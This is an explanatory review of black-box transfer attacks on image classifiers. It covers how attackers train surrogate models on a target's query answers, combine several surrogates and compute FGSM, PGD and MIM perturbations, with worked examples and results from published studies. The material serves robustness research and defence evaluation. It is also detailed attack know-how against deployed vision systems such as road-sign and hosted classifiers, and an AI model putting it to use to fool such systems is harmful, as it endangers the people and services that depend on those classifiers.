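# Black-box transfer attacks on defended image classifiers: FGSM, PGD, MIM, CW and EAD

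## What is a transfer attack, and what does the attacker know?

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of an image and returns a label, such as "stop sign" or "pug". An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately and slightly altered so that the classifier mislabels it but a person still recognizes what it shows. The direct way to make one is to compute which pixels to change from the classifier's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In a transfer attack, the attacker doesn't know the weights of the classifier under attack (the target model). They instead make the adversarial image using their own classifier (the surrogate model) and submit it to the target, hoping the same alteration works there too. Five methods of computing the alteration recur in research on this subject: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD), the momentum iterative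 method (MIM), Carlini and Wagner's attack (CW) and the elastic-net attack (EAD).

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, carried out a complete transfer attack on a neural network that sorts photographs of German road signs into 43 classes. They had trained this target on 35,000 photographs, but for the attack they allowed themselves only to send it images and read the labels it returned. They labelled 1,000 other photographs with the target's answers and trained a surrogate on them, adding altered copies over several rounds. The surrogate's accuracy was only 71.42%. They then used the surrogate alone to calculate a small change to every pixel of each test photograph, and sent the altered photographs to the target. Across three such surrogates, each surrogate misclassified more than 98% of the altered signs, and the target misclassified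 between 64.24% and 69.03%. A network classified one altered stop sign as a yield sign, although the image looks unchanged to a person.

### Logits, loss and the gradient

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The class with the highest probability becomes the label. For example, if a network with three classes, "stop", "yield" and "speed limit", produces the logits 4, 2 and 1 for a photograph of a stop sign, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%.

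The loss measures how badly this output fits the correct label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Here the loss is about 0.17. If altering the photograph changes the logits to 2.5, 3 and 1, the probability of "stop" drops to 35%, the loss rises to about 1.05, and the predicted label becomes "yield".

Training uses gradients to adjust a classifier's weights so that the loss on fixed images falls. An attacker can use the same calculus to adjust the pixels so that the loss rises, keeping the weights fixed. This requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL(f(x), y) for a classifier f, an image x and its correct label y. The gradient has one number for every pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The attacker brightens pixels where the number is positive and darkens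 them where it is negative. Calculating the gradient takes little compute but requires the model's weights, so an attacker who lacks the target's weights calculates it on a surrogate.

Very small shifts in pixel values can change a classifier's label. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures, and moved every pixel value in the direction of the gradient's sign by the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. This changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, assigned to the photograph. They explain that the small shifts add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting every input by ε in the harmful direction moves the score by εmn. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs.

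### How large is a perturbation?

A norm reduces a whole perturbation to a single number. Suppose three grey pixels with values 100, 150 and 200 become 103, 150 and 196, so the changes are +3, 0 and −4.

- The L1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes: 3 + 0 + 4 = 7.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5.
- The L∞ norm (also "max norm") is the largest single change: 4.

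Each norm allows a different kind of change. If all three pixels change by 4, the L∞ norm is 4, the L1 norm is 12 and the L2 norm is about 6.9. If only one pixel changes, by 7, the L1 norm falls to 7 but the L∞ norm rises to 7. An attacker under an L∞ limit therefore tends to change every pixel a little.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an experiment allows, usually expressed as an L∞ limit. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, sets it at 16/255, so a pixel with the value 100 may end up anywhere from 84 to 116. Experiments on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, often allow 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 76 grey levels out of 255 and nearly five times as much. Goodfellow and colleagues defended a similar budget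 of 0.25 on MNIST by arguing that a pixel in these images is essentially either ink or no ink, and people can still read the digits. How severe a given ε is thus depends on the dataset, and success rates measured under different budgets are hard to compare.

### What counts as success?

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer between models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested them on Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model and training data they knew nothing about. In one of the better cases, a photograph of a pug altered to pass for a sea lion was labelled "sea seal" and "ocean". Of the targeted images made on a single surrogate,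 57% received labels unrelated to their real content, but only 2% received a label close to the intended one. For images made on four surrogates at once, the figures were 76% and 18%. Liu and colleagues judged by eye which labels were close enough, since Clarifai's labels differ from ImageNet's. They also altered the images heavily, with a root-mean-square change per pixel value (the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values) of about 24 grey levels for the single surrogate and about 31 for the four.

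Three rates describe how a classifier fares. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified images that it labels correctly. The attack success rate, in the plain form that Wang and colleagues use, is the share of adversarial images on which the target's label differs from the true one:

attack success rate = (adversarial images with f(x′) ≠ y) / (all adversarial images)

Here x′ is the altered version of x. Some authors count only images that the target labelled correctly before they were altered, which can change the attack success rate considerably. Defence accuracy is the share of adversarial images that the target still labels correctly. If 380 out of 1,000 adversarial images fool a classifier, the attack success rate is 38% and the defence accuracy is 62%.

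A defended classifier's accuracy under attack means little without the accuracy of the same classifier undefended. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) therefore subtract the undefended accuracy from the defended accuracy in *Beware the Black-Box*, a study of nine defences. If an attack leaves the undefended network with 40% accuracy, they consider a defence effective only if it adds at least 25 percentage points. If the undefended network still gets 99% right, there is almost nothing to gain, and they require only that the defence not reduce accuracy.

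### What does the attacker hold?

Attacks differ mainly in what they assume the attacker knows. The table follows the scheme of Mahmood and colleagues. In it, "labels" means only the class that the target predicts for a query, and "scores" means the full list of class probabilities or logits.

| Attack | Target's weights | Scores | Labels | Training data | Where the perturbation comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
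| White-box | yes | yes | yes | not needed | the target's own gradient |
| Score-based | no | yes | yes | not needed | many queries |
| Decision-based | no | no | yes | not needed | many queries |
| Pure transfer | no | no | no | yes | a surrogate trained on the original labels |
| Adaptive transfer | no | no | yes | all or part | a surrogate trained on the target's answers |

Score-based and decision-based attacks use only queries to the target model and build no surrogate. A score-based attack estimates the gradient from how the scores change with the input, while a decision-based attack sees only labels and searches for the point where the label changes.

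A pure transfer attacker trains the surrogate on the data and labels that the target's owner used, and never queries the target before submitting the finished images. The surrogate is therefore the same whatever defence the owner has installed. Mahmood and colleagues treat this as the weakest attacker in their study, and so as close to the best case for the defender. Liu and colleagues had even less information than the table lists when they attacked Clarifai, since they downloaded ready-made ImageNet models and had no access to the company's data.

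In an adaptive transfer attack, the attacker trains the surrogate on the defended target's predictions instead of the original labels. If the defence has shifted the boundary between "stop" and "yield", the surrogate may learn the shift. The attack's strength depends on how much data the attacker has, which Mahmood and colleagues vary from 1% to 100% of the training set. An attacker with very little data can generate more images and label them with the target too, as in the road-sign attack, where none of the attacker's starting photographs came from the target's training set.

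In this literature, "adaptive" also describes white-box attacks that an expert designs against one particular defence, using the model's weights. "Defence-specific white-box attack" is a better name for these, because they have little in common with the other kind of adaptive attack.

### The discovery of transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) were surprised to find that adversarial images transfer between networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they looked for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that would change a network's label, and they expected its exact form to be specific to one training run. To check, they split the 60,000 MNIST training images into halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on one half, and network C, built like A, on the other. Images made to fool A also fooled B in 26.2% of cases and C in 5.9%. These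 rates are modest, but random noise of the same size caused errors in only 2% to 3% of cases. When they enlarged the perturbations from an average of 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, images from A fooled B in 98% of cases and C in 43%, while noise of the larger size still caused errors in under 3%. So the perturbations exploit something that the networks share even when they have no training images in common.

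Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, found that adversarial examples also transfer between classifiers that aren't neural networks. They made adversarial digits on a logistic regression model, a simple classifier without hidden layers. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of them and a decision tree 87.42%, although both work on quite different principles. Deep networks were the most resistant targets, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the source of the images. The researchers then used Amazon's and Google's hosted services to train digit classifiers, trained surrogates with 800 queries to each, and obtained misclassification rates of 96.19% and 88.94%. Both rates are for a budget of 0.3 and include digits that the services would have misclassified anyway, as each service got about 8% of unaltered digits wrong.

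Transfer still depends heavily on the pair of models. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, MIM perturbations computed on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, in 57.9% of cases. They fooled ViT, a vision transformer that processes the image as a sequence of patches, in 14.5% of cases.

### Adversarial training and gradient masking

Adversarial training, one of the oldest defences, adds adversarial images to the training process. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on a loss that gave equal weight to the clean image and to the same image after an FGSM perturbation, recomputing the perturbations throughout training to match the current weights. The error rate on white-box FGSM images fell from 89.4% for an undefended network of the same kind to 17.9% for the trained one. The trained network's error rate was only slightly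 higher, at 19.6%, on images made using the undefended network and transferred to it.

A defence can also work by gradient masking, which makes the model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial images. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying. Raising a pixel from 100 to 101 leaves the rounded value at 96, so the output doesn't change and the gradient is zero. An attack that follows the gradient then has no direction to follow. But raising the same pixel to 105 moves the rounded value to 112, so harmful changes still exist well within a budget of 16/255. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) called this condition "obfuscated gradients", and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sorts the defences that produce it into three types. Some break the gradient, as rounding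 does. Others randomise the network or its input, so that the gradient differs from one run to the next. A third type chains so many evaluations together that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

A surrogate without the rounding step has a usable gradient, and images made on it may well cross the target's boundaries. Mahmood and colleagues therefore warn against assuming, as in cryptology, that a system that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less. The assumption fails here because of the attack algorithm, since an attacker who has the weights can also ignore a useless gradient and use a surrogate. Papernot and colleagues, in their work with road signs and digits, measured the gap on an MNIST classifier that they had adversarially trained with a budget of 0.15. At an attack budget of 0.3, FGSM on the target's own weights succeeded in 10.12% of cases and FGSM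 images from a surrogate in 38.54%. After training with a budget of 0.3, the rates were 0.91% and 1.31%. A low white-box success rate can occur whether or not the classifier resists transferred images, so distinguishing the two cases requires an attack that does not rely on the target's gradient.

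## How does the attacker build the surrogate model?

### Training on the original data

A pure transfer attacker trains the surrogate on the original images and labels, using ordinary supervised learning. Mahmood and colleagues do this with CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, all 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes such as "cat", "frog" and "truck". Their small surrogate has four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image (64 filters in each of the first two layers, 128 in each of the others), followed by two fully connected layers of 256 units and a softmax over the ten classes. They train it for 100 passes through the data. The undefended target is trained on the same data but is a much deeper network, a 56-layer ResNet with a clean accuracy of 92.78%.

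Many attackers can't get the training data, and collecting and labelling tens of thousands of comparable images is expensive. The adaptive route avoids this by using the target model to label images.

### Training on the target's answers

With unlimited queries, an attacker could simply record the target's answer to every possible image. But a grey MNIST digit has 784 pixels with 256 levels each, which makes 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images. Papernot and colleagues first tried querying with random noise, and surrogates trained on the answers learned nothing useful, probably because noise looks nothing like the images the target was built for. Their algorithm starts from a few realistic images instead and multiplies them:

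1. Collect a small starting set, for example ten images of each digit.
2. Choose a network suited to the task.
3. Send every image in the set to the target and record the label it returns.
4. Train the surrogate from scratch on these images and labels.
5. Make one altered copy of each image, add the copies to the set, and go back to step 3.

The copy of an image x is

x_new = x + λ · sign(J(x)[O(x)])

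where O(x) is the label that the target returned and J(x) is the surrogate's Jacobian. This is a table with one row for each class and one column for each pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the surrogate's output for that class rises as that pixel gets brighter. The label picks out one row, and the sign function reduces every entry in it to +1 or −1 (or 0, if the entry is 0). Suppose the target labels an image "7", λ is 0.1, and a certain pixel has the value 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the entry for that pixel in the row for "7" is −0.3, the pixel becomes 0.4 in the copy. If the entry is +0.02, it becomes 0.6.

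The copies therefore lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly. If the surrogate is wrong about a copy, the target's label corrects it in the next round. Papernot and colleagues aim to approximate the target's class boundaries rather than to build an accurate classifier, because adversarial images have to cross those boundaries.

### Tests on hosted classifiers

Papernot and colleagues tried the algorithm on MetaMind, an online service that trained neural networks for its customers. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and after 36 hours the service gave them access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, without revealing its architecture or training method. They then built one surrogate starting from 150 digits from the MNIST test set, and another starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, in case the first benefited from the similarity between MNIST's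 training and test images.

Over six rounds of copying, the first surrogate's accuracy rose from 24.86% to 81.20% and the second's from 18.70% to 67.00%. The set doubled each round, growing from the 100 drawn digits to 6,400 images. The researchers then used FGSM with a budget of 0.3 to alter the MNIST test digits. MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the images made on the first surrogate and 78.72% of those made on the second.

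An attacker can't judge a surrogate by its accuracy alone. The second surrogate was 14 percentage points less accurate than the first, yet its adversarial images transferred almost as well. In the road-sign attack, a surrogate that started from 500 photographs reached 60.12% accuracy, while two others that started from 1,000 reached 71.42%. The less accurate surrogate's images fooled the target about as often or more often.

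Papernot and colleagues attacked Amazon's and Google's services using neural and logistic regression surrogates, and compared the two types at different numbers of queries. The table shows the share of altered digits that each service mislabelled, again at a perturbation budget of 0.3.

| Queries | Amazon, neural surrogate | Amazon, logistic surrogate | Google, neural surrogate | Google, logistic surrogate |
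|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with two refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Amazon's documentation indicated that its classifier was a logistic regression, which probably explains why a surrogate of the same kind needed only 800 queries. These were undefended classifiers of handwritten digits under a generous budget, so the counts show how few queries the attack can need on an easy task.

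The first refinement in the table's middle row flips the sign of λ every few rounds. Without it, repeated steps push pixels past pure black or white, and the attacker has to clip them. After nine rounds, a neural surrogate trained with the flip gave the same label as a local neural target on 89.28% of test digits, compared with 78.01% without it. The second refinement limits the doubling by copying only κ randomly chosen images per round after the first σ rounds. Starting from n images, ρ rounds then require n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ) queries instead of n·2^ρ. With 100 starting images, σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. With both refinements, agreement with the target drops to 82.90%, which is still better than with the original algorithm.

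Only the surrogate needs usable gradients. Papernot and colleagues also trained surrogates to imitate a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares an image with stored examples, and a decision tree. Neither has a gradient to follow. Neural surrogates trained with the sign flip agreed with the nearest-neighbour classifier on 85.67% of test digits but with the decision tree on only 61.10%, perhaps because a tree's output changes in jumps.

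The same property defeated defensive distillation, a form of gradient masking that trains a network on softened class probabilities, which shrinks its gradients near the training images. FGSM computed directly on the distilled target mostly failed, but FGSM computed on a surrogate succeeded at all three distillation strengths tested.

Later work removed the need for real images. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of twenty black-box attacks, describes DaST, a method by Zhou and colleagues in which a second network generates the queries. The attacker trains this generator to produce images on which the surrogate and target disagree, with an added loss term that spreads the images across all classes. Meanwhile, the attacker trains the surrogate to match the target's outputs on those images.

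### From 50,000 images to 400,000

Mahmood and colleagues test defences with Papernot's algorithm but give the attacker far more data to start with. In the strongest version, the attacker has all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and relabels them by querying the defended target. The algorithm runs for four rounds with λ = 0.1, and the surrogate is the same small convolutional network as in the pure attack.

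| Round | Images with labels from the target | Copies added after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 400,000 | 400,000 |

Each round of their pseudo-code labels the images, trains the surrogate on them and then makes synthetic copies, so the 400,000 copies made in the last round are never sent to the target for labelling. The final surrogate learns from 400,000 labelled images, of which 350,000 are synthetic. An attacker who stores earlier answers needs 400,000 queries, while one who resends the whole set each round needs 750,000. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing with 60,000 training images, the same procedure ends with 480,000 labelled images.

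That is more than sixty times the 6,400 images in the MetaMind attack, and a commercial service might well notice or charge for so many queries. This matters less in a test of defences, which aims to find out what a well-equipped attacker could do. But it complicates the comparison with the pure attack, because the adaptive surrogate has different labels and also trains on eight times as many images. If it produces better adversarial images, either difference could be the reason.

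### When the target can raise an alarm

Two of the nine defences that Mahmood and colleagues study can reject an image instead of classifying it. Buffer Zones runs several classifiers, each with its own secret transformation of the input, and returns a class only if they all agree. The Odds Are Odd adds random noise to copies of the image and tests whether the logits shift in a way typical of adversarial images. Both label a rejected image "adversarial", which amounts to an eleventh label on CIFAR-10.

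An attack succeeds only if the target returns a wrong label other than the alarm. If the target labels 200 of 1,000 adversarial images correctly, assigns 450 to a wrong class and flags 350, the attack success rate is 45%, although 80% of the images did not receive their true label.

When training the surrogate, Mahmood and colleagues drop every image that sets off the target's alarm. If they kept these images, the surrogate would need an eleventh class for them, and an untargeted attack might push images into that class unless the attacker rewrote the loss to prevent it. They leave open whether a surrogate trained with the alarm class would do better.

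The attacker loses data by dropping the flagged images. A surrogate with ten classes also has no Jacobian row for the alarm, so a flagged image can't produce a copy, and 400,000 becomes an upper limit. Mahmood and colleagues think this loss of data helps explain why both defences did comparatively well on CIFAR-10. They add that this works only if the detector is accurate and flags few ordinary images, since a defence that rejects clean images is of little use to its owner.

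### Which architecture?

The attacker usually knows what kind of input the target takes, and so can at least choose a suitable type of network. Papernot and colleagues trained nine surrogate architectures against a single MNIST target and concluded that the choice has a limited effect, though their figures suggest that it matters most when the attacker has to keep the perturbation small. With FGSM at a budget of 0.4, adversarial examples from the surrogate that copied the target's architecture fooled the target in 75.74% of cases, while the rates for the other eight ranged from 43.48% to 65.95%. The largest drop came from removing all the convolutional layers. At still larger budgets the differences shrank, and the eight levelled off between 72.24% and 80.21%.

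A surrogate similar to the target does not guarantee better transfer. Liu and colleagues compared five ImageNet networks: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Untargeted adversarial images made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 83% of the time, slightly more often than images made on the two other ResNets (82% and 79%). Transfer also depends on direction, since images made on ResNet-152 fooled GoogLeNet 89% of the time, but images made on GoogLeNet fooled ResNet-152 only 61% of the time. All five are convolutional networks. The gap between convolutional networks and vision transformers is much wider in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, so an attacker today has more reason to consider network type than these early results suggest.

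### Several surrogates at once

An attacker who doesn't know which surrogate suits the target can use several together. Liu and colleagues reasoned that an image which fools several different networks is more likely to fool another one. For a targeted attack with k surrogates, they minimise

−log(α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + … + α_k p_k) + c · d(x, x′)

Here pᵢ is the probability that surrogate i assigns to the attacker's chosen label, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. The second term penalises the distance between the original and the altered image, but they set its weight c to zero and controlled the size of the change through the optimiser's step size. They weighted the surrogates equally. In each of 100 iterations, they computed a step for each surrogate and added the steps together.

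The formula averages the networks' probabilities rather than their losses. If one surrogate gives the chosen label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Averaging their separate losses, 0.11 and 2.30, would give 1.20. Averaging probabilities therefore lets a high probability from one network make up for a low one from another. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that the targeted images did not always fool even the surrogates used to make them, with success rates between 63% and 99%. Mahmood and Rathbun describe a later targeted attack by Li and colleagues that averages the logits instead.

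Liu and colleagues treated each of the five networks in turn as the target and used the other four as surrogates, on 100 images that all five classified correctly. The table compares using all four surrogates with using only the best one for each target.

| Target | Untargeted, best single | Untargeted, four | Targeted, best single | Targeted, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 81% | 100% | 4% | 38% |
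| ResNet-101 | 87% | 99% | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 98% | 3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 81% | 94% | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

Using several surrogates improved the untargeted attack even though the perturbations were smaller, with a root-mean-square change of about 17 grey levels compared with 22 to 24 for single surrogates. The targeted perturbations were larger than with single surrogates, at about 30 levels compared with 23. Size alone probably doesn't explain the targeted improvement, because Liu and colleagues also enlarged the perturbations made on single surrogates and the chosen labels still didn't transfer. Similarity between the surrogates and the target may have helped, since the three ResNets had the highest targeted success rates as targets, and the surrogates for each included the other two.

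The benefit of using several surrogates depends on how the attacker computes the perturbation. The figures above come from an optimiser that takes many steps. When Liu and colleagues used single-step gradient methods on the same four surrogates, targeted images transferred no better than those made with one surrogate. They suggest this is because a single step can only move the image along one line, and few of ImageNet's 1,000 labels occur on that line.

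### Which gradient attack to run on the surrogate

Once the surrogate exists, the attacker can run any white-box method on it. Papernot and colleagues compared FGSM, which changes every pixel a little, with their own method, which changes a few pixels a lot, and found that the two transferred similarly well when the total change was similar. According to Mahmood and Rathbun, the adaptive attack is generally most effective with MIM, which accumulates gradients over many steps. Their paper is a survey of earlier tests, but its conclusion is consistent with the study of nine defences, in which MIM did best against the undefended networks on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST.

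Mahmood and Rathbun report a 74% success rate for the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 under an L∞ limit. RayS, a decision-based attack, reaches 99.8% in the same setting. Mahmood and Rathbun caution against using such figures to rank attacks that make different assumptions. RayS also needs new queries to the target for each image it alters, whereas an attacker with a finished surrogate can make any number of adversarial images without querying the target again.

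## How do FGSM, PGD and MIM compute a perturbation?

FGSM, PGD and MIM all use the gradient of the surrogate's loss to search for the altered image x′ with the highest loss within a fixed perturbation budget:

maximise L(f(x′), y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f is the surrogate, x the original image and y its correct label. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), a comparison of 15 attacks, calls the result a "constrained" perturbation. With CW, the attacker instead looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. For a deep network, the attacker usually can't find the exact maximum within the budget, so FGSM approximates it in one step, and PGD and MIM in several.

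### One step: FGSM

FGSM treats the loss as if it were linear around the original image. Write g for the gradient ∇ₓL(f(x), y) and δ for the perturbation. Then

L(f(x + δ), y) ≈ L(f(x), y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The first term on the right doesn't depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximise the sum. The L∞ limit applies to each pixel value separately (−ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε), which means that the attacker can choose every δᵢ without regard to the others. If gᵢ is positive, the product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ = +ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is largest when δᵢ = −ε. Either way the pixel adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss, and no other choice within the budget adds more. The exact maximiser of the linearised loss is therefore

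x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient.

For example, take an image with three pixel values, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2, 0.01) and ε = 8/255. The signs are (+, −, +), so FGSM changes the pixels by (+8, −8, +8)/255. The linearised loss rises by 8/255 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.01), or about 0.022. The third pixel contributes only 1.4% of the rise but moves as far as the first, because leaving it unchanged wouldn't let the other two change any more.

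Under an L2 limit, unlike an L∞ limit, a larger change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. The best step is then proportional to the gradient itself, ε · g/‖g‖₂. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017), which introduced MIM, calls this the fast gradient method. A step with the same L2 norm as the example above would change the pixels by about (+12.9, −5.1, +0.3)/255. It would raise the linearised loss by more, about 0.029, but the first pixel would exceed the L∞ limit of 8/255.

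The choice of signs matters far more than the size of the changes. If the attacker moved every pixel by ε in a random direction, the terms gᵢδᵢ would be as likely to be negative as positive, and their expected sum would be zero. Goodfellow and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why training on random noise gives little protection. A network they trained on digits with random changes of ±0.25 still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images.

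For logistic regression, FGSM finds the perturbation that maximizes the loss under an L∞ limit. The loss depends on the image only through a weighted sum of the pixels and rises as that sum moves towards the wrong class, so the best perturbation shifts each pixel in the direction set by the sign of its weight. It is the same for every image of a class. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, and a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

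In a deep network the gradient changes along the step, so the linear approximation gets worse as the step gets longer. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear for FGSM to work, partly because designers choose nearly linear components that are easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption. Many networks are piecewise linear, so a straight path through the space of images crosses a series of regions, and the network is exactly linear within each one. The FGSM image usually lay in a different region from the original, and paths in the FGSM direction crossed more regions than paths in random directions. The paper concludes that this refutes the linear explanation of adversarial examples. But the number of regions doesn't show how much the slope changes between them, and a function with many short linear pieces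 can still be nearly linear overall.

Accuracy shows the drawback of a long step more clearly. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using Inception v3, a convolutional network, as both surrogate and target. A budget of 2 grey levels cut its accuracy roughly in half, but raising the budget to 32 had little further effect. The same researchers' follow-up, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), likewise found that the error rate under FGSM stayed between about 63% and 69% for all budgets from 2 to 32. If the loss were linear, a perturbation sixteen times as large should do far more damage.

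### Several small steps: BIM

The basic iterative method (BIM), also known as I-FGSM, recomputes the gradient after every small step:

x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y))}

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the clipping keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and inside the valid range from 0 to 255. Consider a pixel with the value 100, an ε of 8 and a loss that rises until the pixel reaches 104 and then falls. The gradient at 100 is positive, so FGSM moves the pixel to 108, past the peak at 104. With a step size of 1, BIM reaches 104 and then stays close to it, because the gradient is negative above 104 and the next step moves the pixel back.

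Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of one grey level and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. This gives 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 steps for a budget of 16. They chose the rule by trial so that pixels could reach the edge of the budget with a manageable amount of computation.

Another common choice is α = ε/T for T steps. The steps then can't add up to more than ε, so the attacker only has to clip the pixels to the valid range. With ε = 16 and T = 10, Dong, Liao and colleagues fooled Inception v3 with 100% of the BIM images they made on it, compared with 72.3% of the FGSM images. BIM's advantage on the surrogate doesn't extend to other models.

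### A random start and a projection: PGD

PGD takes the same kind of steps as BIM but begins at a random point within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)))

where Π is the projection, which replaces an image outside the permitted set with the nearest one inside it. Under an L∞ limit, the nearest image is the one in which every pixel that has gone too far returns to the edge of its own interval. If the original value is v on the 0–255 scale and the step produces v′, the projected value is

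min{255, v + ε, max{0, v − ε, v′}}

Suppose a pixel has an original value of 100, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. The pixel can take any value from 92 to 108. The random start puts it at 103, and its gradient is positive at each of the next three steps.

1. The pixel moves from 103 to 105. This is within the interval, so the projection leaves it alone.
2. It moves from 105 to 107, again within the interval.
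3. It moves from 107 to 109, which is 9 levels away from the original value, and the projection returns it to 108.

The pixel stays at 108 while its gradient is positive. If the gradient turns negative, the next step lowers the pixel to 106. For a nearly white pixel whose original value is 252, the interval is 244 to 255 because 260 is above the maximum pixel value.

Papers differ in how they separate BIM from PGD. *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification* (Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) describes PGD as BIM with a projection instead of clipping, but the two operations are identical under an L∞ limit. They differ under an L2 limit, where the projection shrinks the whole perturbation. With an L2 budget of 5, a perturbation of (6, 8) becomes (3, 4). The most useful distinction is PGD's random start. The software library described in *Adversarial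 Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) runs BIM as L∞ PGD without it. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) adds that PGD needs clipping to the budget, since the random start may already have moved a pixel close to its limit and the attacker can choose any step size.

A deep network's loss can have many local maxima within the budget, and PGD reaches only one of them from a single starting point. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at clearly different images, and the directions between them were close to perpendicular. But the final losses for each original image were close together, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues therefore conjecture that other attacks that use only gradients won't find much higher losses than PGD.

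Restarts still made some difference in their white-box tests. On an MNIST classifier they had adversarially trained, PGD reduced accuracy to 93.2% with 40 steps and one start, and to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts, which took 50 times as much computation. A transfer attacker who restarts PGD has to choose the best run by the surrogate's loss, but the image with the highest loss on the surrogate may not have the highest loss on the target.

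### A running sum of gradients: MIM

BIM and PGD choose each step from the current gradient alone. If a pixel's gradient changes sign, the pixel turns around, even if every earlier gradient pointed the other way. MIM, also called MI-FGSM, instead keeps a running sum of the gradients and takes the sign of that sum. It starts from the original image with a sum of zero and repeats two operations:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y) / ‖∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)‖₁

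xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The decay factor μ sets how much of the old sum the attacker keeps. Optimisation researchers call this heavy-ball momentum, after a ball that rolls on through small dips and bumps.

In an example with a two-pixel image and a decay of 1, the first gradient is (3, −1). MIM divides it by its L1 norm, 4, so the sum becomes (0.75, −0.25) and the step is (+, −). BIM takes the same first step, so both attacks compute the same second gradient, (−1, −1). MIM divides this by its L1 norm, 2, and adds the result, (−0.5, −0.5), to the sum, which becomes (0.25, −0.75). MIM therefore steps (+, −) again, whereas BIM steps (−, −), as PGD would from the same point. If the step size is 1.6 grey levels, MIM has now raised the first pixel by 3.2 levels, and BIM has returned it to its original value.

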